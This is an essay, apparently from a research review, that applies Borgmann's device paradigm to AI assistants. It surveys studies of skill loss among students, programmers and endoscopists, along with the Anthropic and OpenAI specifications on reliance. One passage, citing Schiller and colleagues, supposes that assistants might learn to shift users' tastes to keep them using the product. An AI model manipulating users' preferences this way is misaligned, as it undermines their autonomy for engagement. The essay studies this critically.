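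An agent that oversteps fails this requirement, and its user has to supervise it much as the lord had to supervise his steward. This is a good reason to doubt that such agents fully fit Borgmann's description, but a poor reason to think that their makers are aiming at something other than a device. A device can be faulty and still be meant to work unattended, like a boiler that comes on in July when its owner wants one he can forget about.

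### Two programmers

Whether an assistant relieves its user of skill and attention depends a good deal on the user. Suppose two programmers each agree to build a court-booking program for a tennis club. One of them describes it to an assistant in a paragraph, has lunch while it works, tries the result, reports that the confirmation emails don't arrive, and gets a corrected version without ever opening the code.

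His colleague starts with a design that stores each booking as a start time and a length, and asks the assistant what might go wrong. It replies that two members could book overlapping times, and suggests dividing the day into one-hour slots. She rejects this because the juniors have forty-minute lessons. The exchange makes her see that the lessons are the real difficulty, and she settles on twenty-minute slots, with each booking taking as many as it needs. After an hour she can defend every part of the design.

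Cuffari and colleagues call these two ways of working "doing-for" and "doing-with". In doing-for, the assistant follows a directive, such as finding the best place to buy a monitor. In doing-with, the goal is fairly fixed but the way to reach it is open, and the user and the model both contribute text. Her hour also resembles what the theorist Donald Schön called a reflective conversation, in which a designer makes a move, notices how the situation "talks back", and then sees the problem differently. Rost borrows this idea and argues that a language model's response can work the same way for ordinary users. He thinks even its misreadings can be productive, because they make people restate what they want.

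When a user works through a program's design with an AI assistant, the assistant, in Borgmann's terms, mediates her engagement with the design, as skis do with a slope. When another user asks only for the finished program, the assistant procures it for him. He hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. If he is a club's treasurer and the program matters to him only because members keep turning up for the same court, he has no more need to understand the code than a householder has to understand the gas main. The first user's engagement may not last, either. If she gets tired and starts accepting suggestions without reading them, the exchange will still look like a conversation, but the assistant will be procuring the program for her too.

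A person who delegates nearly everything can still be left with some effort, though Borgmann wouldn't have valued all of it. Cuffari and colleagues argue that a chatbot's smoothness can leave its user with more interpretive work than a conversation with a person would, partly because only the user has purposes of her own. The office workers whom Hua describes work hard too. But Verbeek distinguishes exertion from meaningful involvement, and a person can spend a tiring hour rewording requests, or checking a contract that a machine drafted, without getting better at writing or at law.

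Hua proposes software that would deliberately restore some demands, including checkpoints that add "critical friction" and modes that support people while they compose. Borgmann might have called these good burdens if the person cared about the writing. In an accounts department they would be a sensible safety measure.

### Scores, recordings and empty heads

Borgmann's work on computers helps show what kind of product a machine-written text is. The bibliography on the University of Montana's *Faculty and Staff* page lists "Artificial Intelligence and Human Personality" (1994) and "Semiartificial Intelligence" (2000), which appeared in a collection on Heidegger and cognitive science. *Holding On to Reality* (1999) is about information in general and distinguishes three kinds, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.

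Natural information is about the world, as when a sudden drop in temperature means that a storm may be coming. Cultural information, such as a recipe, a map or a musical score, is for making or doing something, and it takes a person who can read it to use it. Technological information presents itself as the reality, as when a CD delivers music to people who can't read a note. Borgmann saw technological information as a rival to reality because it supplies the result without requiring the skill.

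Some products of AI systems are more like devices than others. A program that runs at a click is like the CD, and so is a song that an AI system generates. With a recipe from an assistant, somebody still has to do the baking. The toast is closer to a score than to a recording, since the man has to stand up and deliver it, and he can do it badly. But the assistant goes further than the CD in one respect, because it takes over the composing, which was most of the burden of the toast. A CD replaces the players but still depends on a composer. Borgmann counted writing among the focal practices, along with reading and storytelling, so he would have had reason to object to handing it over.

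Hua applies the device paradigm to this loss. A keyboard made people put their thoughts in order, commit to words and keep a long text coherent. Hua thinks this discipline was useful as well as tiresome, because it shaped what people could think. With AI, a person states an intention and the text appears, so Hua calls typing "fully transparent, fully commodified". That description is hard to reconcile with the verification bottleneck, since a fully commodified product wouldn't need so many auditors. The loss also has more to do with composing than with typing. A doctor who dictates a letter sentence by sentence doesn't use a keyboard but still has to decide what to say next.

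In a 1998 essay, Borgmann worried about a similar loss in schools and criticised an education in which students learn how to find information instead of learning the information itself. The complement to having the world's database at one's fingertips, he wrote, is "to have nothing in your head". He granted that freedom from the burden of memory is a kind of liberty, but he thought it came close to vacuity. In his view, an empty-headed person is worse off than an empty-headed computer, because the computer at least has a user to guide it, while the person is at the mercy of whatever society happens to favour.

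This comparison doesn't hold for AI assistants, because they give guidance as well as take it. A user's lack of knowledge is therefore more of a handicap than it was with a search engine. The programmer could reject one-hour slots only because she knew about the junior lessons. A student who asks an assistant for an account of the French Revolution can't spot a wrong date if he knows no dates. The main burden left after delegation is checking the result, which takes the kind of knowledge that delegation lets people do without.

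Such worries are old. Schiller and colleagues retell Plato's story of the god Theuth, who offers writing to King Thamus as an elixir of memory. Thamus replies that it will serve only for reminding, and that people will come to depend on it. Hardly anyone now regards writing as a danger, and much of what people call knowledge would be impossible without it. This precedent is a good reason to be wary of confident predictions, including Borgmann's. He could answer that a person still has to read a book, just as a person has to play a score, while an assistant can do the reading as well. Experiments can test whether students who use assistants end up knowing less.

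### Instruments, devices and companions

Rosauer's *A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* is the fullest application of Borgmann's ideas to AI assistants. Rosauer combines the device paradigm with the philosopher Martin Buber's distinction between relating to someone as an It, defined by a function, and as a Thou, a person one meets. He also borrows the writer Andy Crouch's contrast between instruments and devices, and builds on Noreen Herzfeld's division of AI's roles into tool, partner and surrogate. He acknowledges that the result isn't always consistent with Borgmann or Buber.

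In an instrument relation, a technology extends what a person can do through effort or skill, and the person can understand how it works. In a device relation, it supplies a result for little effort, by means that the user can't see or explain. Skill and understanding don't always occur together. In Rosauer's own example, racing drivers may handle their cars brilliantly and have no idea how the engines work.

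This matters for assistants because nobody can fully explain how they work inside. If people had to be able to explain a thing to use it as an instrument, nobody could use an assistant as one. The programmer who argued through her design is a reason to give more weight to skill than to explanation. She was plainly working, and she understood the bookings and tennis lessons she needed to understand.

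In a companion relation, the technology stands in for a person. Sometimes it replaces somebody else, as when a chatbot acts as a friend or lover. Sometimes it replaces the user, and Rosauer's examples are prompting an AI to write an apology or a research paper that the user submits as his own. On this classification, the wedding toast involves more than a device relation, because the assistant stands in for the brother.

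Rosauer thinks the product differs in kind as well. A fireplace and a heating plant produce the same heat, but he thinks a chatbot doesn't produce the same presence as a person. He admits that he hasn't argued for this and is following Herzfeld, who denies that a computer has consciousness, emotions or a will of its own. A reader can agree with him about the toast without settling anything about machine minds. The guests want to hear what the brother thinks of his sister, and a text that he didn't write and may not mean can be warm and funny without fully giving them that.

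The problem is older than AI, and it comes in degrees. A man who reads the assistant's draft, recognises his own feelings in it and rewrites the ending has restored much of his own involvement in the writing.

Rosauer argues that machines spared people physical labour but eventually led to sedentary lives, and to an industry of gyms and marathons to make up for them. He expects AI to leave people intellectually "out of shape" in the same way, perhaps within a generation or two, and urges them to keep writing for themselves as practice. His forecast rests on this analogy, and he offers no data for it. The gyms are also slight evidence against his pessimism, because they show that people can replace a lost burden with one they choose, at least if they have the time and money.

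Schiller and colleagues describe a step beyond all three of Rosauer's relations, though they draw on Heidegger and the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler rather than Borgmann. With a simple furnace dial, a person feels cold and then turns up the heat. An assistant that learns its user's habits may predict what he wants and supply it first, which Schiller and colleagues call interception. They point out that preferences and behaviour shape each other, so a man who keeps accepting the suggested restaurant may come to like that sort of restaurant.

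They imagine two ways this could go, and acknowledge that both are speculative. An assistant might hold people to the tastes they already have, because predictable users are easier to serve, or it might learn to shift their tastes to keep them using it. In either case, the assistant would take away the user's burden of working out what he wants, which a central heating plant does not do.

### The system, the use and the default

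The two programmers could have used the same assistant on the same day, so being a device can't be a fixed property of the system. It belongs more to the use, as Rosauer holds. But people rarely choose each use from scratch, because an assistant has a default response to short requests that don't say what kind of help is wanted. A man who types "wedding toast for my sister" gets a toast. If he would rather write it himself, he has to know that he can ask for questions and an outline instead, and then do so. The default is device-like in the sense that it puts the extra effort on the person who wants to do the thing himself, even though some uses of the assistant are not device-like.

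A defender of the assistant could reply that the default only follows the request. The man asked for a toast, and an assistant that responded with questions about the groom would be ignoring him. This limits how much anyone can blame the system. But many requests are less definite, such as "Help me with a toast," which could mean writing it for him or helping him write it. The developer's choices then have much more influence on what he gets. Defaults can also differ between products built on the same model. For example, a tutoring program can open with a question, while an email program can offer a button that writes the reply.

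Preference training accounts for only part of this default, because a model trained on examples of good answers already tends to write the toast before preference training begins. The largest step away from the man's own writing is therefore the automation itself. Books of ready-made toasts were a smaller step in the same direction, and they involved no training. The assistant's speed comes mostly from chips and software, and its ubiquity from distribution. When the assistant writes programs, some of the push towards a finished product comes from training that rewards passing tests.

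Preference training makes an assistant more uniform and polished. It can remove the questions and the outline that a minority of raters wanted, and it can reward agreeable manners, which makes the assistant an even less moody servant. But it has no built-in bias towards finished products, since raters who valued questions would produce an assistant that asks them. So the premise that preference training selects for better devices is true when raters judge only the product, but it could be false if they judged what the user had done.

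Researchers could measure this contribution by giving the same few hundred open-ended requests to one model before and after preference training and counting how often it hands over a finished product when it could have helped the user make one. If the two counts were close, better instructions to raters would change little, and developers who wanted a different default would have to start with the examples.

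## What studies of users show about skill and engagement

Borgmann's theory implies that people who have an assistant deliver the finished thing and relieve them of everything else should lose skill, or never gain it. They should also put in less effort, feel less that the work is theirs, and have less to do with other people while doing it. Researchers can measure these effects, at least roughly, by testing people with the assistant switched off, counting the errors they worked through, asking whether they feel an essay is their own, and looking at what they send to their relatives.

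These measures can't show whether an activity was a focal practice. Most people can no longer cut a quill pen, but they haven't lost anything Borgmann would have regretted. Someone could also stop writing toasts while keeping all their skill at it. The studies bear on the narrower question of whether people who are handed the product still acquire the abilities they used to gain by making it.

### Maths practice at a Turkish school

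*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes and four 90-minute maths sessions. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, others used a tutor version that gave hints but not the answer, and the rest had neither. Then everyone took a test without help.

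KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems correctly than pupils who worked alone, but then scored 17 per cent worse on the test. Pupils with the tutor solved 127 per cent more practice problems correctly and did about as well on the test as those who worked alone.

The Turkish pupils who used the ordinary chatbot got more correct answers but learned less, and the researchers think this is because they used it as a "crutch". This result counts against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view that reward-based training might be adequate for maths homework.

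The tutor prevented the harm, and pupils who used it got more than twice as many practice answers right, but they did no better on the test than pupils who practised with pencil and paper. The trial covered one school, one subject and a chatbot that is now old, and it doesn't show whether the pupils who fell behind caught up by the summer.

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, also reports that pupils who used AI, including high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned. A developer who relied on pupils' ratings would so have had little warning that anything was wrong.

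### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied far fewer people, but much more closely. They paid 52 programmers $150 each to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. One task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the other was to retrieve records and handle missing ones. Half the participants had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a full, correct solution if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

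The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, although everyone who had it finished the second task and four of the 26 people without it did not. Some participants spent as long as eleven minutes writing messages to it.

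Shen and Tamkin then went through the screen recordings and sorted most of the assistant's users by how they had worked with it.

| What the person did with the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix the code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
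| Had it write code and explain it | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The four people who repeatedly had the assistant fix their code took the longest and learned the least. They were working, but the assistant did the part that would have taught them the library. Participants who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it. These findings are close to Verbeek's distinction between exertion and meaningful involvement.

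The groups are tiny, and Shen and Tamkin randomised who had the assistant but not how people used it. A curious programmer probably asks more questions and also learns more, with or without an assistant. The table is therefore a good source of hypotheses but fairly weak evidence for any of them.

The researchers think the people without the assistant learned more mainly because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them. The median was three errors per person without the assistant and one with it. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio handles waiting tasks, so people had to learn how it works to fix them. Borgmann would have considered such an error a good burden, unpleasant until the person is past it.

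Shen and Tamkin had to separate good burdens from bad ones themselves. In a pilot, people without the assistant lost time to Python details unrelated to Trio, such as how to format a string, and only 60 per cent finished. For the main study, the researchers supplied hints on those details and left the Trio problems unchanged. They could do this because they had already decided what people should learn.

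Both groups said they had enjoyed the tasks, so a satisfaction survey would have shown little difference between them. Some participants who had the assistant wrote afterwards that they felt "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to the library. In two earlier pilots on another recruitment platform, many people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, 35 per cent in the first pilot and about 25 per cent in the second, which had firmer warnings. This suggests that the temptation to use AI is strong when the task means nothing to the person doing it.

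Shen and Tamkin's experiment lasted about an hour and used a programming library that no participant needed for a job. It had no group that got help from a person, and a colleague who fixed the code might have harmed participants' skills as much as the AI assistant did.

### Whose essay is it?

Writing is closer to what Borgmann valued than Python programming is, but the main study of writing with AI is the most disputed. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and the lowest sense of ownership of their essays. Fifteen of its 18 members couldn't correctly quote from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

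The memory result is the easiest to interpret. People who can't quote a sentence from an essay they have just finished didn't compose it in any ordinary sense. Neon Vagabond's *Seriously?*, a blog post about the paper, points out that participants mostly had ChatGPT write for them, with 97 requests to write the essay and only 43 for guidance or clarification. The study therefore shows more about people who delegate an essay than about people who develop one in discussion with an assistant.

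The brain recordings show less than the headlines suggested. Weaker connectivity during an easier task is roughly what one would expect, and would presumably also appear in someone using a calculator. The more important claim was that ChatGPT users stayed less engaged when they later wrote without it, which Kosmyna and colleagues called "cognitive debt". But only 18 participants remained for the session that tested this, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argue for a more conservative reading of the results.

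Ownership was hard to measure by asking people about it. Half the ChatGPT group claimed full ownership of their essays, apparently including some who couldn't quote from them. They may have meant that the idea was theirs, or that nobody else had a claim to the text. People can feel that a text is theirs without having done much of the writing, so a high ownership score wouldn't settle Borgmann's question about the activity.

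### Endoscopists after the detector

Studies in medicine provide evidence from people doing their real jobs over months. The system in these studies analyzes the video during a colonoscopy and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth that may become cancer. It is not a chat assistant.

The debate began with a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. At four centres, 19 experienced endoscopists performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced AI detection software and some in the three months after. They found an adenoma, the kind of polyp that most often leads to cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The comparison wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or the time of year could explain some of the drop.

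Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, reported less alarming results. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, and then without it again. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of procedures at first, 39.5 per cent with the software and 36.3 per cent after losing it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the last figure was indistinguishable from the first. Experienced doctors' detection rates hardly changed.

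Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but it didn't. The trial therefore doesn't support the idea that the software permanently improves or damages doctors' visual skills. Individual doctors changed more than the averages suggest. Six did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few procedures in the last stage, in one case only 14, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

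The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians were no longer using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. But few hospitals plan to remove their software, so most doctors will probably be like the Polish doctors, using it nearly every day and occasionally working without it.

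Other studies found stable or better performance. Pedersen and colleagues describe a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline over the three years after the software arrived, and those already good at finding adenomas improved faster. The doctors may have improved simply because they had three more years of practice. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with the software did better in their later independent work. With only six doctors, one talented trainee could account for much of the difference.

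A colonoscopy is done for the patient's health, not the doctor's engagement, and Borgmann did not object to safer medicine. The doctor's skill matters here because the software can miss a polyp or be unavailable. These doctors also kept most of their work, since they still steered the instrument, examined the bowel wall, decided what to remove and removed it. That may be why their losses of skill are smaller and less consistent than those of people who had an assistant do the whole task.

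### Beginners who lost nothing

An early experiment found that beginners did better with an AI code generator and no worse afterwards. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), some beginners could use Codex, an OpenAI model that turned plain instructions into code. They completed more of their code-writing tasks, worked faster, made fewer errors and produced code that was much more correct than that of beginners without it. The two groups then did equally well at changing code without the generator. A week later the Codex group scored slightly higher on a test, though the difference could have been chance.

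This seems to contradict the Turkish trial, where ready answers led to worse scores. A likely reason is that the beginners had to modify the code themselves, so they couldn't treat it as finished. That is a guess, because the researchers didn't test a version without the modification tasks. Learners with more programming experience also seemed to benefit more, which would fit the idea that people need some skill to make use of help.

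Larger records of practice outside the laboratory suggest something similar. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests where nothing stops anyone from using AI. It distinguishes people who substitute AI for practice from those who use it to complement practice, and looks for traces of AI use in their records. Stronger traces were associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users linked to the rosters of two elite student competitions. Among newer users who reached one of these competitions, those whose records had shifted further towards AI use tended to do better in contests where AI was forbidden.

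The Codeforces study comes about as close as any evidence to answering Borgmann's question about what people actually do with the CD player. A committed minority seems to use AI in a way that helps, or at least does no harm, while the rest on average do not. The study's explanation is that the competitions select for people who have kept practising. People who were already devoted to the activity found a good use for the assistant, but this doesn't show that the assistant would make anyone devoted.

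*PAUSE* (2026) describes a larger analysis of students, with less detail about individuals, covering 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, study time fell sharply on the problems that AI could most easily answer, and this later hurt students' performance on questions they had to answer under supervision. Many other things in students' lives changed over those ten years, but the drop on these particular problems suggests that AI contributed.

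### Who did the central part

The studies' findings are more consistent than their headlines suggest. People tended to keep or gain skill when they still did the central part of the task, and to lose it when the assistant did that part. The Turkish trial is the best evidence because it compared two kinds of help directly. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot could have it solve the problem, while pupils with the tutor still had to solve it themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people with low scores had the assistant write or fix the code, while most of the others at least worked to understand it themselves.

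This matches Borgmann's distinction between equipment that mediates engagement and equipment that procures a result. It also improves on that distinction. The two programmers with the highest scores began as the delegators did, by having the assistant write the code, but then asked about it until they understood it. So an assistant isn't a device for someone just because it delivers a finished product. The person can treat the product as material to work on, as the man with the toast would if he crossed out the jokes he didn't believe and wrote his own ending.

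The comparison with skis is too generous to the assistants in one respect. Skis let a person do something she couldn't do nearly as well without them, whereas the Turkish tutor left pupils no better at maths than pupils who practised alone, and Shen and Tamkin don't claim that even the best way of using their assistant was better than having none. Evidence that a well-designed assistant makes people more skilled than they would otherwise have become is still limited, and much of it comes from small studies or from people who were already skilled.

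A sceptic could also say, with some truth, that "the central part" is whatever the researchers happened to test. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because they expect remembering exact syntax to matter less as AI spreads. Someone who thinks the central skill of programming will soon be describing clearly what a program should do could dismiss their quiz on the same grounds. The rule is useful only if someone names the central part beforehand, and which part is central depends on the person's purpose. No part of the court-booking code is central for the tennis club's treasurer, so a test of how well he understands it would measure knowledge he never wanted.

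### Messages people wished they had written

None of these experiments is very close to a wedding toast, but a study of real conversations comes closer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. They looked for signs that a conversation might lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't match what they cared about.

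Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. In the worst relationship cases, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages, which came with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before replying, and sent them almost word for word.

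In about fifty cases, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, then came back regretting it. They complained that "it wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their own intuition. The wording is approximate, because a model wrote the summaries and paraphrased them to protect privacy. Still, the complaint is almost exactly what we would expect from Borgmann's theory, because these people got the text they wanted but missed some of what they needed from writing it themselves.

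Regret of this kind appeared in only 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about one in 5,500. The true rate is probably higher, since the researchers could see regret only if a user complained in the same conversation. They also couldn't count the people who sent a drafted message, made up after a quarrel and never thought about it again, who may be far more numerous.

Users' ratings of these conversations matter for preference training. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average where people had already acted on Claude's words and shown regret. Users thus approved less of being told what to say once they had said it and regretted it, much as the shoppers in the hindsight experiment approved of advice only until the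 television arrived.

The researchers also tested a preference model, or reward model, on 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over people's decisions. They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one the preference model scored highest. Selecting by score neither raised nor lowered the rate of answers that took over decisions by much.

The study has weaknesses that Sharma and colleagues mostly acknowledge. A Claude model classified the conversations, and they report that over 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The thumbs ratings apply to whole conversations, and few people give them. Sharma and colleagues also concede that the higher ratings might reflect a real and lasting wish to have someone else decide.

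Their framework treats lost skills differently from Borgmann's. They say a sailor who gains satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars hasn't been disempowered, because he can still perceive the world accurately and act on his values. Borgmann would probably have agreed that the ship was safe, but asked about the sailor's relation to the sky. A measure based on regret can't detect a loss that nobody regrets, and people may well stop missing a practice once they have forgotten what it was like.

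Less is known about how AI use affects people's relationships. *PAUSE* cites a 2023 experiment in which AI-drafted email replies were more polished and more uniformly positive, but recipients who suspected AI involvement trusted the sender less. A bride who suspects that AI wrote her brother's toast might react the same way. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to people's psychological or social well-being. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses "cognitive debt" to mean a team's gradual loss of a shared understanding of its own system. Her use of the term is closer to Borgmann's concern than the one about individual brains, because colleagues who have to explain their code to one another have a reason to talk.

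### Time saved and time passed

Most of the experiments were short. Shen and Tamkin's took about an hour and the Turkish trial four class sessions, while Borgmann was thinking of practices that people keep up for decades. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled studies can measure whether people are acquiring skill, but not at the scale at which people now use AI. Usage data has that scale, but mostly shows people using skills they already have. The paper doesn't claim that the evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

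The experiments also used assistants that are now out of date. Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which need less from the user than a chat assistant does, to have a worse effect on learning. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, since writing questions was part of the little thinking their delegators did.

A larger omission is that none of these studies recorded what people did with the time they saved, and some found no time savings. The programmers with an assistant weren't significantly faster, and the Norwegian endoscopists took slightly longer to examine patients when they had the software. Where students did spend less time studying, they could have spent the extra hours on a part-time job, a choir or a phone. Borgmann would need this information as much as his critics would. He would have approved of an assistant that wrote forty status reports and got the manager home for dinner.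 He would have guessed that most of the saved time goes to the screen, but no one has the evidence to check.

Researchers, teachers and employers set the tasks in these studies. Some of the programmers without an assistant said they found the Trio tasks fun, but none had taken up Trio for its own sake. A more relevant study would recruit people who had a toast or a eulogy to give, randomly offer them either a finished draft or questions and an outline, and interview them and some of the guests a year later. The interviewers could ask what they remember of the speech, a question based on the last of Borgmann's affirmations.

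## What current specifications say about reliance and the user's own activity

The studies suggest that people tend to keep a skill when they still do the central part of the work. Whether an assistant leaves that part to them depends partly on what its developer counts as help. Anthropic and OpenAI both set this out in their behaviour specifications, revised in 2026, and both reject the idea that pleasing the user is enough.

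### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* describes how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave, and Anthropic also uses it in training. The philosopher Amanda Askell wrote most of it, with Claude as the main intended reader. Anthropic released it in January 2026 and expects to keep changing it, according to Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026).

Anthropic lists five things that Claude should pay attention to when someone gives it a task, and writes that it doesn't define helpfulness as "naive instruction-following" or pleasing the user.

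| Consideration | What it covers | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | The result the person wants now, read neither too literally nor too loosely | Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several |
| Final goals | The purpose behind the request | Someone who asks for one bug to be fixed wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs |
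| Background desiderata | Standards the person wouldn't think to mention | Claude should stay in the programming language the person is using |
| Autonomy | The person's right to decide things in their own life | Claude can object to a way of fixing a bug, but should then fix it that way |
| Wellbeing | The person's long-term flourishing | Someone who will lose their job if the code fails may be under stress that Claude should consider addressing |

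Claude is supposed to balance these considerations and look for the most plausible reading of the request. Anthropic warns it against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants and tells it to ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

Under the wellbeing section of Anthropic's specification, Claude shouldn't encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their real interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Anthropic's example is someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it. The exceptions are when a person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or when Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is bad for them. If someone comes to Claude for emotional support, for instance, it can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of it.

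Anthropic contrasts Claude with apps that hold people's attention at the expense of their long-term interests. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend does them good. This standard addresses people spending too much time on a product. Borgmann's complaint was nearly the opposite, since devices such as central heating take up none of their owner's evening. An assistant that writes a user's toast in ten seconds and is never used again would meet Anthropic's standard fairly easily.

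A less noticed passage comes closer to Borgmann. Claude can draw on what Anthropic calls "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life to serve people's long-term wellbeing without imposing its own idea of the good. Anthropic says people generally see flattery and isolation as corrosive and moralising as disrespectful, and they see encouraging "genuine connection" and supporting a person's growth as signs of care. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say preferences leave out thick concepts like these. Suggesting that the man ring his mother for a story would fit them well, though Anthropic doesn't say which kinds of growth or connection matter, or how to weigh them against a quick answer.

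Other parts of the constitution support giving the quick answer. Anthropic writes that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and it wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. It is also wary of narrow rules. It fears that training Claude always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic might teach Claude to care more about covering itself than about the person. A rule that Claude must always ask people to try first could go wrong in the same way, and a carer with a eulogy due in the morning would have good reason to resent it.

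### OpenAI's Model Spec

The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, has a framework of five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI now calls the model "GPT" rather than "the assistant" because people use its models in so many settings.

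The value closest to Borgmann's concern is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI uses the term to mean strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", and has added a default on supporting it. The earlier *Model Spec* (2025) let people override some defaults because OpenAI considered them helpful in many cases but not for every user. A user who wants only the finished text can therefore presumably ask for it and get it.

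The change may be smaller than the new headings make it look. OpenAI says the five values were already in the document, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano* (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

The most relevant passage, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, describes two ways a model can fail. If it takes instructions literally or aims at immediate approval, it is least useful in the cases its users didn't foresee. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces the person's judgement with its own. To avoid both failures, OpenAI has GPT consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they had overlooked, or to a chance to think more slowly. GPT can raise these points,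 but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has made.

OpenAI gives the examples of a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email and one who might recognise that "a choice that seems harder in the moment" better serves their deeper commitments. The first resembles the case of the Claude users who sent relatives a drafted message and then complained that it wasn't them. The second resembles Borgmann's threshold of effort. But OpenAI says GPT can raise such things "when appropriate", and most of the difficulty is in deciding when that is.

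Other examples in the new version show how GPT should use what it already knows about a person. In one about comparing job offers, described by Infobae, GPT can take into account that the user has mentioned wanting predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports another, about a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. When this user later asks for a chocolate fondant, ChatGPT should ask one question and place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the order is for cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask.

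The sweets example is well designed. A standing instruction to an assistant works much like Borgmann's idea of putting the television in the basement. One question is a much smaller obstacle, but the user chose it and can ask for a larger one.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so the examples teach a model little about hard cases. The angry email has this weakness, since nearly everyone has regretted sending one. Few people regret a well-received toast, so the same instruction gives much less guidance on whether GPT should mention that the man might like to write his own.

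In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. OpenAI does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes this as evidence of usefulness. By that measure, someone who returned every week to have another letter written would look like a success, even if their own letter-writing had declined.

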